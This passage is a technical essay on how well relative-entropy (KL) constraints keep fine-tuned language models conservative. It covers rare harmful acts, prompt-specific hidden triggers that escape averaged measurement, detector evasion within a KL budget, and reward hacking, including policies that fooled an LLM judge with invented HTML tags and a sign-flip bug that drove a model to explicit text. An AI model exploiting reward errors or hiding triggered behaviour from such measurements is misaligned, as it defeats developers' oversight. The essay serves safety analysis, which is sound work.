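| 99% of deletions careful | 1.08% | 0.01% | 98.9% | 0.68 |
| Same, with the deletion rate fixed at 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 2.25 |

The agent meets the requirement almost entirely by not doing its job. The reference policy already does nothing half the time and hardly ever deletes carefully, and the relative entropy is lowest when the agent does more of what was already common.

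This effect is not unique to relative entropy. If the developer instead required *every* deletion to be careful, the solution would be the reference policy conditioned on meeting that requirement. Discarding the careless deletions leaves 0.5 parts careful deletion to 50 parts inaction, so the agent deletes files 0.99% of the time. Training an agent to imitate only its runs that meet the requirement has the same target policy. Similarly, a chatbot can't reduce the number of medical questions users ask, but if 99% of its medical answers must be correct, the easiest way to meet that requirement is to refuse more of the questions.

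Milder corrections have smaller effects, but these can add up. Suppose another agent acts half the time and half of its acts are careful. Requiring three quarters of its acts to be careful lowers its rate of acting to 46.7%, as in Judy's case. If the developer then makes this policy the new reference and sets the careful share back to half, the rate falls further, to 43%, even though the agent is exactly as careful as it was at the start.

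The problem can be fixed by also specifying how often the agent acts. For the office agent, fixing the deletion rate at 50% gives the last row of the table. The two requirements together determine the probabilities of careful deletion, careless deletion and no deletion. These outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so the solution is Jeffrey conditioning, and the careful deletions are as varied as before. Training with a KL penalty has the same optimum if the reward is 4.6β for a careful deletion, −4.6β for a careless one and 0 for leaving the folder alone. Both the positive and the negative reward are needed to keep the deletion rate at 50%. If the only reward is −9.2β for careless deletions, 99% of deletions are still careful, but the agent deletes files 1% of the time. If the only reward is 9.2β for careful deletions, it deletes files 99% of the time.

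A designer should fix the rate when inaction is a failure, as with an agent that warns nurses about abnormal test results. Such an agent would be useless if it stayed silent 99% of the time, however careful its few warnings were. Leaving the rate free makes sense when inaction is a safe fallback, as it is if a person can tidy the folder later. The policy that mostly stops deleting makes about 45 times fewer careless deletions than the fixed-rate policy. It also relies less on behavior that the reference rarely showed, since it only doubles the probability of a careful deletion, while the fixed-rate policy multiplies it by 99. If the reference rarely made backups because it was bad at making them, many of the new backups might not work.

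A designer who wants something in between can set a minimum rate. If the agent must delete files in at least a quarter of cases, the relative entropy is 1.26 nats.

Fixing the overall deletion rate may still not be enough when tasks differ. Suppose half of the folders are easy and half are hard. The reference deletes files in half of the folders of each kind, and 50% of its deletions are careful in easy folders but only 1% in hard ones. If the developer requires that 99% of all deletions be careful and that the overall deletion rate stay at 50%, minimum relative entropy raises the rate to 87% in easy folders and lowers it to 13% in hard ones. To keep the agent working on the hard folders, the developer has to fix the rate separately for each kind.

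## Does a small relative entropy keep rare harmful acts rare?

The second meaning of "conservative" is that harmful acts which the reference policy almost never takes should stay rare. A small relative entropy ensures this only if it is far below the values developers use in practice. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a relative entropy of 10 nats in some experiments. At that value, a new policy can take an act in three quarters of its responses even if the reference policy takes it in only one response in a million.

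### The general guarantees

Cohen and colleagues point out that an act with zero probability under the reference must keep zero probability, because the relative entropy would otherwise be infinite. But this guarantee rarely applies to language models, because the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities never gives zero. A token has zero probability only if the software removes the least likely tokens before each draw, and the guarantee then applies only if developers treat this truncated distribution as the reference.

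For acts that are merely unlikely, the best-known guarantee is Pinsker's inequality, which appears in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) among other standard facts. For any event A, with relative entropy in nats,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(D(P‖Q) / 2).

Pinsker's inequality implies that no event's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points when the relative entropy is 0.02 nats. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use the inequality to limit how much fine-tuning can change a model's average benchmark score, although their limit is twice as high as it needs to be. This use is sensible because a slightly lower score does little harm, but a 10-point increase in the probability of revealing a stranger's address would be a disaster. The inequality limits the difference between two probabilities, while whether an act stays rare depends on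 their ratio. Above 2 nats, the inequality provides no information because its limit exceeds 100 points, and no probability can change by more than that.

### The exact bound for one act

A sharper bound follows from the data-processing inequality: applying the same procedure to samples from two distributions never increases the relative entropy between them. Let the procedure read a response and report only whether it contains a certain act. If the reference takes the act with probability q and the new policy takes it with probability p, then

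D(P‖Q) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies this bound to the event that a model solves a mathematics problem. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) notes that the bound is tight, because Jeffrey conditioning gives the policy of least relative entropy that takes the act with probability p, and this policy meets the bound exactly. The table gives the least relative entropy, in nats, needed for each rise in probability.

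| New probability of the act | Minimum by Pinsker's inequality | Exact minimum, reference probability one in a million | Exact minimum, reference probability one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 1.06 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| 100% | 2 | 13.8 | 27.6 |

Raising the probability of a harmful act from one in a million to 1% requires only 0.08 nats, much less than the 0.51 nats needed to make the shop's chatbot casual half the time. In a service with a million conversations a day, that would increase harmful acts from about one a day to about 10,000.

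A KL constraint penalizes such a rise only slightly, because relative entropy averages the log density ratio over the new policy's responses. The ratio for the harmful act is high, at 9.2 nats, but an act in 1% of responses contributes only 0.092 nats to the average, and the slight fall in the probability of everything else subtracts 0.010. The penalty becomes high only once the new policy takes the act often. Cohen and colleagues expect the constraint to prevent such a rise because they consider the penalty high when the new policy takes an action far more often than the reference does.

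Starting from a safer reference doesn't help much. The bound implies that p is at most (D + log 2)/log(1/q), so this limit depends on the reference's probability q only through its logarithm. With a budget of 10 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million act can rise to 76%, and that of a one-in-a-trillion act can still rise to 39%. To be sure that a one-in-a-million act does not double in frequency, a developer needs a budget of about 0.0000004 nats, which is too small for any useful training.

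These figures show what a budget permits, but training may not use it. For training with a KL penalty to raise the act's probability from one in a million to 1%, the proxy reward for the act must exceed the reward for the alternatives by about 9.2β. At β = 0.05 that gap is 0.46, and a reward model could easily make an error that large. But if the reward never favors the harmful act, the reward itself keeps the act rare and the penalty adds little.

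Ten nats would allow much less harm if every response accounted for about the same amount. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, prove a bound of this kind for the event that a model copies a protected work. Suppose the log density ratio is close to its average, k nats, in all but a share δ of responses. Then the event's probability is at most about eᵏ times its probability under the reference, plus δ. For 10 nats and a one-in-a-million act, this is 2.2% plus δ. Unfortunately, the dangerous policies are the ones that break the assumption. A policy that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its responses, and otherwise copies the reference, has an extreme density ratio in exactly that 1%, so δ is at least 1% and the bound can't rule the catastrophe out. (A cap on the density ratio itself, which is a different measure of change, would remove the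 δ.)

### Long responses

Developers often quote relative entropy per token, which makes it look smaller. An average of 0.02 nats per token over a 500-token response is 10 nats in total, enough to raise the one-in-a-million act to 76%. The policy can use all 10 nats on a single token and match the reference on every other token. For a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens before it answers, the same average gives 100 nats, enough to make an act certain even if its probability under the reference was 10⁻⁴³. To guarantee that the one-in-a-million act stays below 0.1% in a 500-token response, the average would have to be under 0.000012 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total, because in their experiment with a teacher agent, longer chats with the same total budget did not make the agent's odd behavior any less frequent.

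A harmful act can be short, and measurements suggest that a few tokens often determine whether a model complies with a dangerous request. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of the Llama-2 and Gemma models with the versions from before that training. Across harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests, the per-token relative entropy between the two versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

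Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found a similar pattern in a small reasoning model. They compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without an extra safety instruction on 500 harmful requests. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was concentrated on words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and on formatting marks that begin a title or a list. This comparison measures the effect of a safety instruction, which training may not reproduce.

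Not every method produces this pattern. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) reports change spread evenly over all positions for a method that optimizes each response at the time of use. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded reasoning models during training for recognizing harmful intent in their reasoning as well as for answering safely. On safety prompts, the relative entropy from the original model stayed high throughout the response. Two models can therefore have the same total relative entropy but differ greatly in where they changed. When a safety-trained model is the reference for further training, a change to the first few tokens may be enough to restore compliance with harmful requests, and averaging over a long answer makes that change hard to detect.

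### Averages over prompts

Averaging relative entropy over prompts also hides changes that affect only a few of them. Suppose a new policy matches the reference exactly on 99.9% of prompts, and on the other 0.1% it always takes the act to which the reference gives a one-in-a-million probability. The relative entropy is 13.8 nats on those prompts, but only 0.014 nats when averaged over all prompts.

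Taking the act in 0.1% of responses to every prompt would cause just as many harmful acts overall, at a relative entropy of 0.006 nats. The concentrated version therefore has a somewhat higher relative entropy, but it can be much worse. If the affected prompts all contain a certain phrase, anyone who discovers the phrase can trigger the act whenever they like. A developer who measures relative entropy on 100 randomly chosen prompts has a 90% chance of missing all the affected ones and measuring exactly zero.

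Pinsker's inequality does not solve this problem. *NeuronGuard* (2026) uses it to compare a model with a copy that has some neurons switched off. Because the square root is concave, a limit on the average relative entropy also limits the average change in probability. At 0.014 nats, the act's probability can change by at most 8.3 percentage points on average over prompts. In the example, it changes by 0.1 points on average but by almost 100 points on the prompts that matter.

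An uneven spread over prompts can also be a sign of success. Sun and colleagues found that their trained models had high relative entropy on safety prompts and very low relative entropy on general prompts, which is what a developer wants from safety training. A hidden trigger for harmful behavior would produce the same kind of pattern. Looking at the prompts with the largest values would help a developer find either change, but someone would still have to read the responses to tell whether the change was harmful.

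*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging over prompts by enforcing a separate relative entropy budget for each one while the model writes. It combines a powerful model, which may have memorized copyrighted books, with a weaker, safe model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the software draws from a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, giving the powerful model as much weight as the budget allows. It saves unused budget for later tokens, and it reduces the budget at the start if the prompt itself looks like memorized text. By the chain rule, the total relative entropy from the safe model then stays within the budget for every prompt.

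The guarantee is useful here because copying a long passage requires many unlikely choices in a row. If the safe model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 5%, the whole passage has a probability of about e⁻¹⁵⁰. A budget of 20 nats, the tightest that He and colleagues tested, then limits exact copying to about 14% of responses. The same budget would allow an act that has a one-in-a-million probability under the safe model to happen every time. So relative entropy protects better against harms that require a long, specific text than against those that a single word or click can cause.

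### Blindness to meaning

Suppose the reference answers a question with "yes" half the time and "yeah" the other half, and the new policy always writes "yes". The relative entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is more than eight times the 0.08 nats for a catastrophe in 1% of responses. Measured by relative entropy, the policy with the catastrophes has changed less.

This follows from the axiom of invariance to relabeling, under which swapping the names "yeah" and "transfer the money" leaves the relative entropy unchanged. The axiom is reasonable for inference, since a scientist's conclusions should not depend on which outcomes would be unpleasant. But it is a serious drawback for a safety limit, because even a tight limit can stop a model from dropping a harmless verbal habit and still allow a dangerous act.

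A large divergence sometimes marks an important choice. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure built from two relative entropies. In one version of the training, over 98% of token positions showed almost no divergence. The original model then wrote answers to competition problems, with the trained model's token substituted at some of the positions where the two diverged most. About 38 substitutions per answer raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. In the reverse experiment, inserting about 29 of the original model's tokens eliminated the trained model's gain.

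Most of those 29 tokens looked to a human reader like reasonable alternatives, so exempting a change from the penalty just because the new word looks like a synonym would be risky. But the experiment concerned changes that training made to solve problems, so it does not show that large divergences are important in general, or that small ones are safe.

Some researchers choose by hand which tokens relative entropy should count. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by minimizing its relative entropy from a teacher model. Minimizing it over the whole vocabulary also changes the probabilities of tokens that the model needs for other tasks, which hurts general performance, so the method counts only a small set of safety-related tokens. This makes the training more precise, but it depends on choosing the right tokens beforehand.

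### Adding constraints on named harms

A defender of minimum relative entropy can reply that a designer who cares about a particular harm should add a constraint against it. For example, the designer can require that the model reveal an address in at most one conversation in ten million, then minimize relative entropy subject to both this constraint and the requirement of a casual tone.

This reply is right about the mathematics, and such requirements add little relative entropy when the harm is already rare. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) treat safety training as a search for the policy with the least relative entropy among those whose responses all pass a safety filter. As with yes/no rewards, the solution is the reference conditioned on passing, and no event's probability changes by more than the share of responses that the filter rejects. The relative entropy is again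 log(1/A) for an acceptance rate of A, so forbidding a one-in-a-million act takes only 0.000001 nats.

Forbidding a behavior requires a larger relative entropy when the reference model usually does it. If a model complies with a harmful request 99% of the time, the relative entropy of always refusing is 4.6 nats, and a developer must sample about 100 responses to get one acceptable training example. Lee and colleagues avoid sampling so many responses by putting an instruction to refuse in front of harmful requests when they generate the training data. The instruction somewhat changes how often each accepted response appears relative to the others, so the result is no longer exactly the smallest change.

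The requirement is hard to meet in practice. Lee and colleagues trained their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on data from which every harmful response had supposedly been filtered out. On HarmBench, a standard test, 40% of its responses were still harmful, down from 68%. A network trained on a limited sample from the target policy can produce responses that fail the filter, even though the target policy itself never does.

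The filter must also catch the harm reliably, even after training has changed the kinds of harmful responses the model gives. Suppose its detector misses one in a hundred of the reference's harmful responses. If the reference takes a harmful act once in a million responses, it takes the act undetected once in a hundred million. A new policy that never triggers the detector can still take the act in about 58% of its responses within a budget of 10 nats, by using only the versions that the detector misses. Training would find those versions only if the proxy reward favored them, but a reward that favors the act in general would also favor them.

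For each protected work, Vyas et al. compare the new policy with a safe model trained without access to that work. The safe model defines the harm, so they need no detector and nobody has to decide in advance which texts count as copies. He et al. show that this can work in practice. They combined a 70-billion-parameter model with a small safe one, at settings that removed at least three quarters of the excess copying. When writing biographies, the combination got 53% of its factual claims right, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. But the approach needs a model that is known to be safe in the relevant respect. For copying, it is fairly simple to leave a book out of the training data, but no comparable omission would ensure that a model never deletes the wrong files.

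Finally, the designer has to check the rate itself, because a measured relative entropy can't confirm it. If the designer simply samples responses, it takes about three million without the harmful act to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in a million responses. Checking that limit for each prompt separately takes about three million responses per prompt.

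## Does staying close stop a model from exploiting a wrong reward?

Even if relative entropy guards poorly against rare harmful acts, it may still help keep training from exploiting mistakes in the proxy reward, which is a more common problem. A change that is conservative in the third sense avoids this problem by staying where the proxy reward can be trusted. Experiments show that staying close helps, but how much depends on the reward model and the training method. In theory, the outcome depends on how large the reward's rarest errors are and whether they favor bad responses.

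### How true reward rises and falls

Researchers need the true reward of many policies to see when optimization starts to do harm, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses that it had labeled by which was better. They then optimized language models against these proxies by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

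The proxy reward kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the relative entropy from the original policy, the gain in true reward closely follows

- d(a − b d) for best-of-N sampling,
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-N passed a real test. They chose it using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

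According to the formula for reinforcement learning, true reward falls back to its starting level when relative entropy reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. If true reward peaks at 10 nats, a policy at 74 nats is no better than the original, and further training makes it worse. For best-of-N, the factor is 4.

Reward models trained on more data led to higher true rewards and less overoptimization. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less, since true reward peaked at almost the same relative entropy for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This suggests that a safe budget depends more on the reward model than on the policy.

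Whether staying close works also depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning used far more relative entropy than best-of-N to reach the same reward. Gao and colleagues note that a change unrelated to the reward adds relative entropy without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little. They advise against using relative entropy to compare how hard different methods optimize, so a limit that works for one method may be wrong for another.

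Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits their results too, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true reward. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the logarithm may not be essential. The same paper found that policies with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. A tight budget can therefore leave a policy that has learned mainly the crudest features the comparisons reward.

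### How much change the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the budget should depend on the amount of training data. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a budget of K nats and M comparisons, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

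where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part with K follows from a general inequality. For any function f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the relative entropy plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference. Let f be t times the reward's deviation from its average. For a normal reward, the logarithm is then t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

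gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side has its minimum, σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. If the reward is normally distributed under the reference, the tilted policy achieves this gain at every K. That would explain why reward can keep growing with the square root of the relative entropy throughout a training run. The same argument limits losses, so at 10 nats a normally distributed true reward can rise or fall by at most 4.5 standard deviations.

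The part with M comes from the data's limited coverage. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above the average.

A budget above log(1 + 2pM) nats therefore adds no benefit, and this limit rises slowly with more data. Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the bound on the gain by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest true reward grew roughly with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxies, log M fit about equally well.

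In this model, more data lets a policy move further, but nothing makes the true reward fall. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, so a policy that scores well on the proxy also earns a high true reward on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must come from errors that such an ideal proxy would not have.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

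Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given relative entropy but did not measurably improve the true reward. The penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and a later comparison found a larger benefit from the penalty.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares training with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularization. Gradient regularization penalizes steep slopes in the reward, so it favors policies whose reward barely changes when their weights change slightly. Unlike the KL penalty, it doesn't hold the policy near the reference policy. The first row of the table gives the share of responses that a GPT-4.1 model preferred to reference answers, and the other rows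 give accuracy on school math problems.

| Source of reward (policy size) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (3 billion) | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge (1.5 billion) | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Checking program (1.5 billion) | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Checking program (0.5 billion) | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

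With the reward model, all three methods used early stopping, so stopping sooner doesn't fully explain the KL penalty's advantage over no penalty. The judge had access to the correct answers, but without a penalty the policies learned to fool it. A smaller policy trained with the same judge fooled it by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage. When a program checked the answers, the penalty made no real difference for the larger model and reduced the smaller one's accuracy. These results support using the penalty when the policy can exploit the reward, but gradient regularization did better in every row without requiring the policy to stay close.

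### A bug that reversed the reward

A KL penalty can keep a model's text natural without stopping the model from pursuing a wrong reward. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write positive continuations of stories when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals apparently canceled for the penalty, so it still held the model to natural language while training pushed the model toward the lowest possible ratings.

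The instructions told human raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they didn't discover the problem until the run had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop such a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

Without a penalty, another of their models produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty prevents this because the reference model almost never writes that way. But it does not distinguish a good use of fluent language from a bad one. A policy can stay within 10 nats of the reference model, the target for positive sentiment, and still always write explicit text after an opening that the reference model follows with such text once in 22,000 times.

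### Errors with light tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what closeness can guarantee when the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. What closeness can guarantee depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

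Their fourth theorem gives the favorable case: if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets the average true reward grow without bound. The tilt exp(proxy/β) is the product of exp(true reward/β) and exp(error/β). Since the true reward and the error are independent, the tilted policy favors high true reward just as strongly as it would if there were no error.

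Suppose the true reward and the error are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution under the reference. A penalty with coefficient β then raises the average of each by 1/β, at a relative entropy of 1/β² nats. At 2 nats, the proxy reward has risen by 2.83 and the true reward by 1.41, and half of the apparent improvement is real however far training goes. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead, its variance is four times that of the true reward and only a fifth of the improvement is real, though the true reward still rises as the allowed relative entropy increases.

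The theorem needs one more condition, because the tilted policy may not exist under a weak penalty, even when errors are light-tailed. For example, if errors exceed t with probability e^(−t), the tilted policy does not exist when β is 1 or less.

### Errors with heavy tails

With heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small relative entropy. Kwa and colleagues' first theorem proves the underlying fact for any heavy-tailed distribution. Choose a large threshold t, and raise the probability of values above t to c/t. The average then rises by at least about c. The relative entropy is at most about c/t times log(1/q), where q is the reference's probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the relative entropy shrinks toward zero as t increases. (The same property deprives the conditioning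 principle of a solution.)

Suppose that errors exceed t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, and that the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The table uses c = 10, so the proxy reward must rise by at least about 10. It rises by about 20 in each row because errors above t average 2t.

| Errors made more common | Probability under the reference | New probability | Relative entropy (nats) | Largest possible change in true reward |
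|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 0.145 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 0.017 |

The last column illustrates the second theorem. When the true reward is light-tailed, limiting relative entropy also limits the average true reward, and any gain must vanish as the relative entropy goes to zero. For a standard normal true reward, the largest change in the average at relative entropy K is √(2K), whether or not the error is independent of the true reward. If the error is independent and the policy selects responses only for their errors, the average true reward does not change.

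The third theorem extends the result to language models that only write text, because these models can reweight whole responses in any way the construction requires.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but in the table the true reward hardly changes, so the optimization is only wasted. A catastrophe is possible if the true reward has a heavy lower tail, for example because some very rare acts do enormous damage. The first theorem then applies to the damage, and a policy with almost no relative entropy can do unlimited harm on average.

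The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training has to find them. In the example, the reference produces an error above 10,000 about once in 100 million responses. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million continuations in their main experiments, and the largest error in that many responses from the example's reference would be around 1,400. Training that gradually shifts toward high-error responses could find larger errors.

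Kwa and colleagues also note that under a KL penalty, the policies with vanishing relative entropy are only one family of high-scoring solutions. They think it more likely that reward and relative entropy would both keep growing, in which case the true reward might still improve. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. To exploit larger reward errors within the budget, a policy must either exploit them less often or lower the quality of its ordinary responses. Once the errors supply most of the proxy reward, lowering quality reduces that reward less than exploiting the errors less often does.

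### Keeping only high-scoring responses

The problem is not limited to relative entropy. The fifth and sixth theorems apply when a developer samples from the reference and keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. In both, the error is independent of the true reward. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to that of the reference. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

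For a standard normal true reward, the averages among the responses that pass are:

| Type of error | Proxy above 3 | Proxy above 10 | Proxy above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1.75 | 5.1 | 50 |
| Exceeds t with probability 1/t² | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The second row rises from zero and then falls, like the curves Gao and colleagues measured. A proxy reward of 100 almost always comes from a huge error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. But average quality never drops below the reference's.

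*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It too proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a policy that generates random tokens is not a realistic reference.

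Since random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a relative entropy of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Exploiting Starling's extreme errors therefore looked like a very inefficient way to raise reward under a limit on relative entropy.

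These tests measured rewards instead of errors. A light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely, because a heavy tail in the error would have to be cancelled by one in the true reward. A more serious limitation is that a sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy can make an event of that probability certain with a relative entropy of 9.7 nats. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so Kwa and colleagues do not rule out heavier tails.

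Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also say that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test heavier tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so it would not affect best-of-N sampling. But when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with a KL penalty, the true reward, as judged by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed, so the size of the scores alone caused the failure.

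In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the scores unaltered and trained a policy to attack a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token numbers directly, without the prompt. Such attacks can earn very high scores with nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail and kept rising, while a separate reward model's scores for the same output rose and then fell. In both experiments, using a penalty that punishes high density ratios more severely than KL does prevented the decline. This attack is far from normal training, but it suggests that a reward model's scores can have a heavier tail under strong optimization than ordinary samples indicate.

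### Errors that favor bad responses

True reward can fall even when a reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues' favorable results assume that errors are independent of true reward, and they acknowledge that real errors probably are not. They think this explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models appear light-tailed. Gao and colleagues give a plausible mechanism, in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Optimization then lengthens answers until extra length makes them worse, and the largest errors occur on bad answers.

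Even errors that average zero at every level of true reward can limit how much true reward rises with proxy reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from responses in that range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of responses above a proxy reward threshold goes to 0 as the threshold rises. It approaches 1 instead, because the better responses in that range need smaller errors to reach the threshold, but it still cannot grow without limit as it would with independent errors.

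*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption of independence and describes a case in which the expected true reward falls to zero faster as the proxy rises if the error has a lighter tail. Light tails are therefore reassuring only if the errors are also close to independent of quality.

Bounded rewards rule out the heavy-tailed case, and Kwa and colleagues recommend them where they do not distort the goal. Developers of game-playing systems have long clipped score changes to between −1 and 1. But clipping would give a stock-trading agent no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

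Bounding the reward does not prevent ordinary overoptimization either. In the example with three answers, no reward exceeded 3, yet the chatbot came to flatter nearly everyone as β fell. The language model that judged mathematics answers could only give scores from 1 to 5, but policies trained without a penalty still learned to exploit it.

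## What if the reference policy is itself wrong?

The rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" refers to trusted people. Nobody can compute the relative entropy between a policy and a group of people, so developers use a model that imitates people instead. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this model has typically just been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers. A policy can stay close to such a model and still be far from the people the model imitates.

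### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Cohen and colleagues point out that relative entropy does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that if one town is within a mile of a second, and the second is within a mile of a third, then the first is within two miles of the third. Suppose office clerks never delete a client's file without asking, but a model that imitates them deletes one without asking in 1 of 100 cases. The relative entropy D(clerks‖imitator) is only about 0.01 nats, and a new policy that copies the imitator exactly is 0 nats from it. But D(new‖clerks) is infinite, because the new policy sometimes does what the clerks never do.

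The problem remains if the clerks occasionally slip. Suppose they delete a file without asking once in a billion cases, and the imitator does so once in 10,000. D(clerks‖imitator) is then about 0.0001 nats, so the imitation looks nearly perfect. A policy that always deletes the file is 9.2 nats from the imitator, which is within a budget of 10 nats, but 20.7 nats from the clerks. Ruling out a deletion rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 recorded cases without a deletion, and there may be no recorded cases of an unfamiliar situation.

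### Why a careful imitator leaves room for strange acts

Cohen and colleagues argue that such errors follow from good reasoning. Suppose a Bayesian imitator learns from clerks' records up to the end of 2029 and assigns probabilities to two hypotheses. One is that the clerks will carry on as before. The other is that they will do so until 2030 and then do whatever maximizes a certain reward. Both hypotheses fit the records equally well, so no amount of data from before 2030 changes their relative probabilities. If the second hypothesis had a probability of one in a million at the start, it still has that probability when 2030 begins. A policy that maximizes the reward from then on is therefore at most 13.8 nats from the imitator, however many actions it takes.

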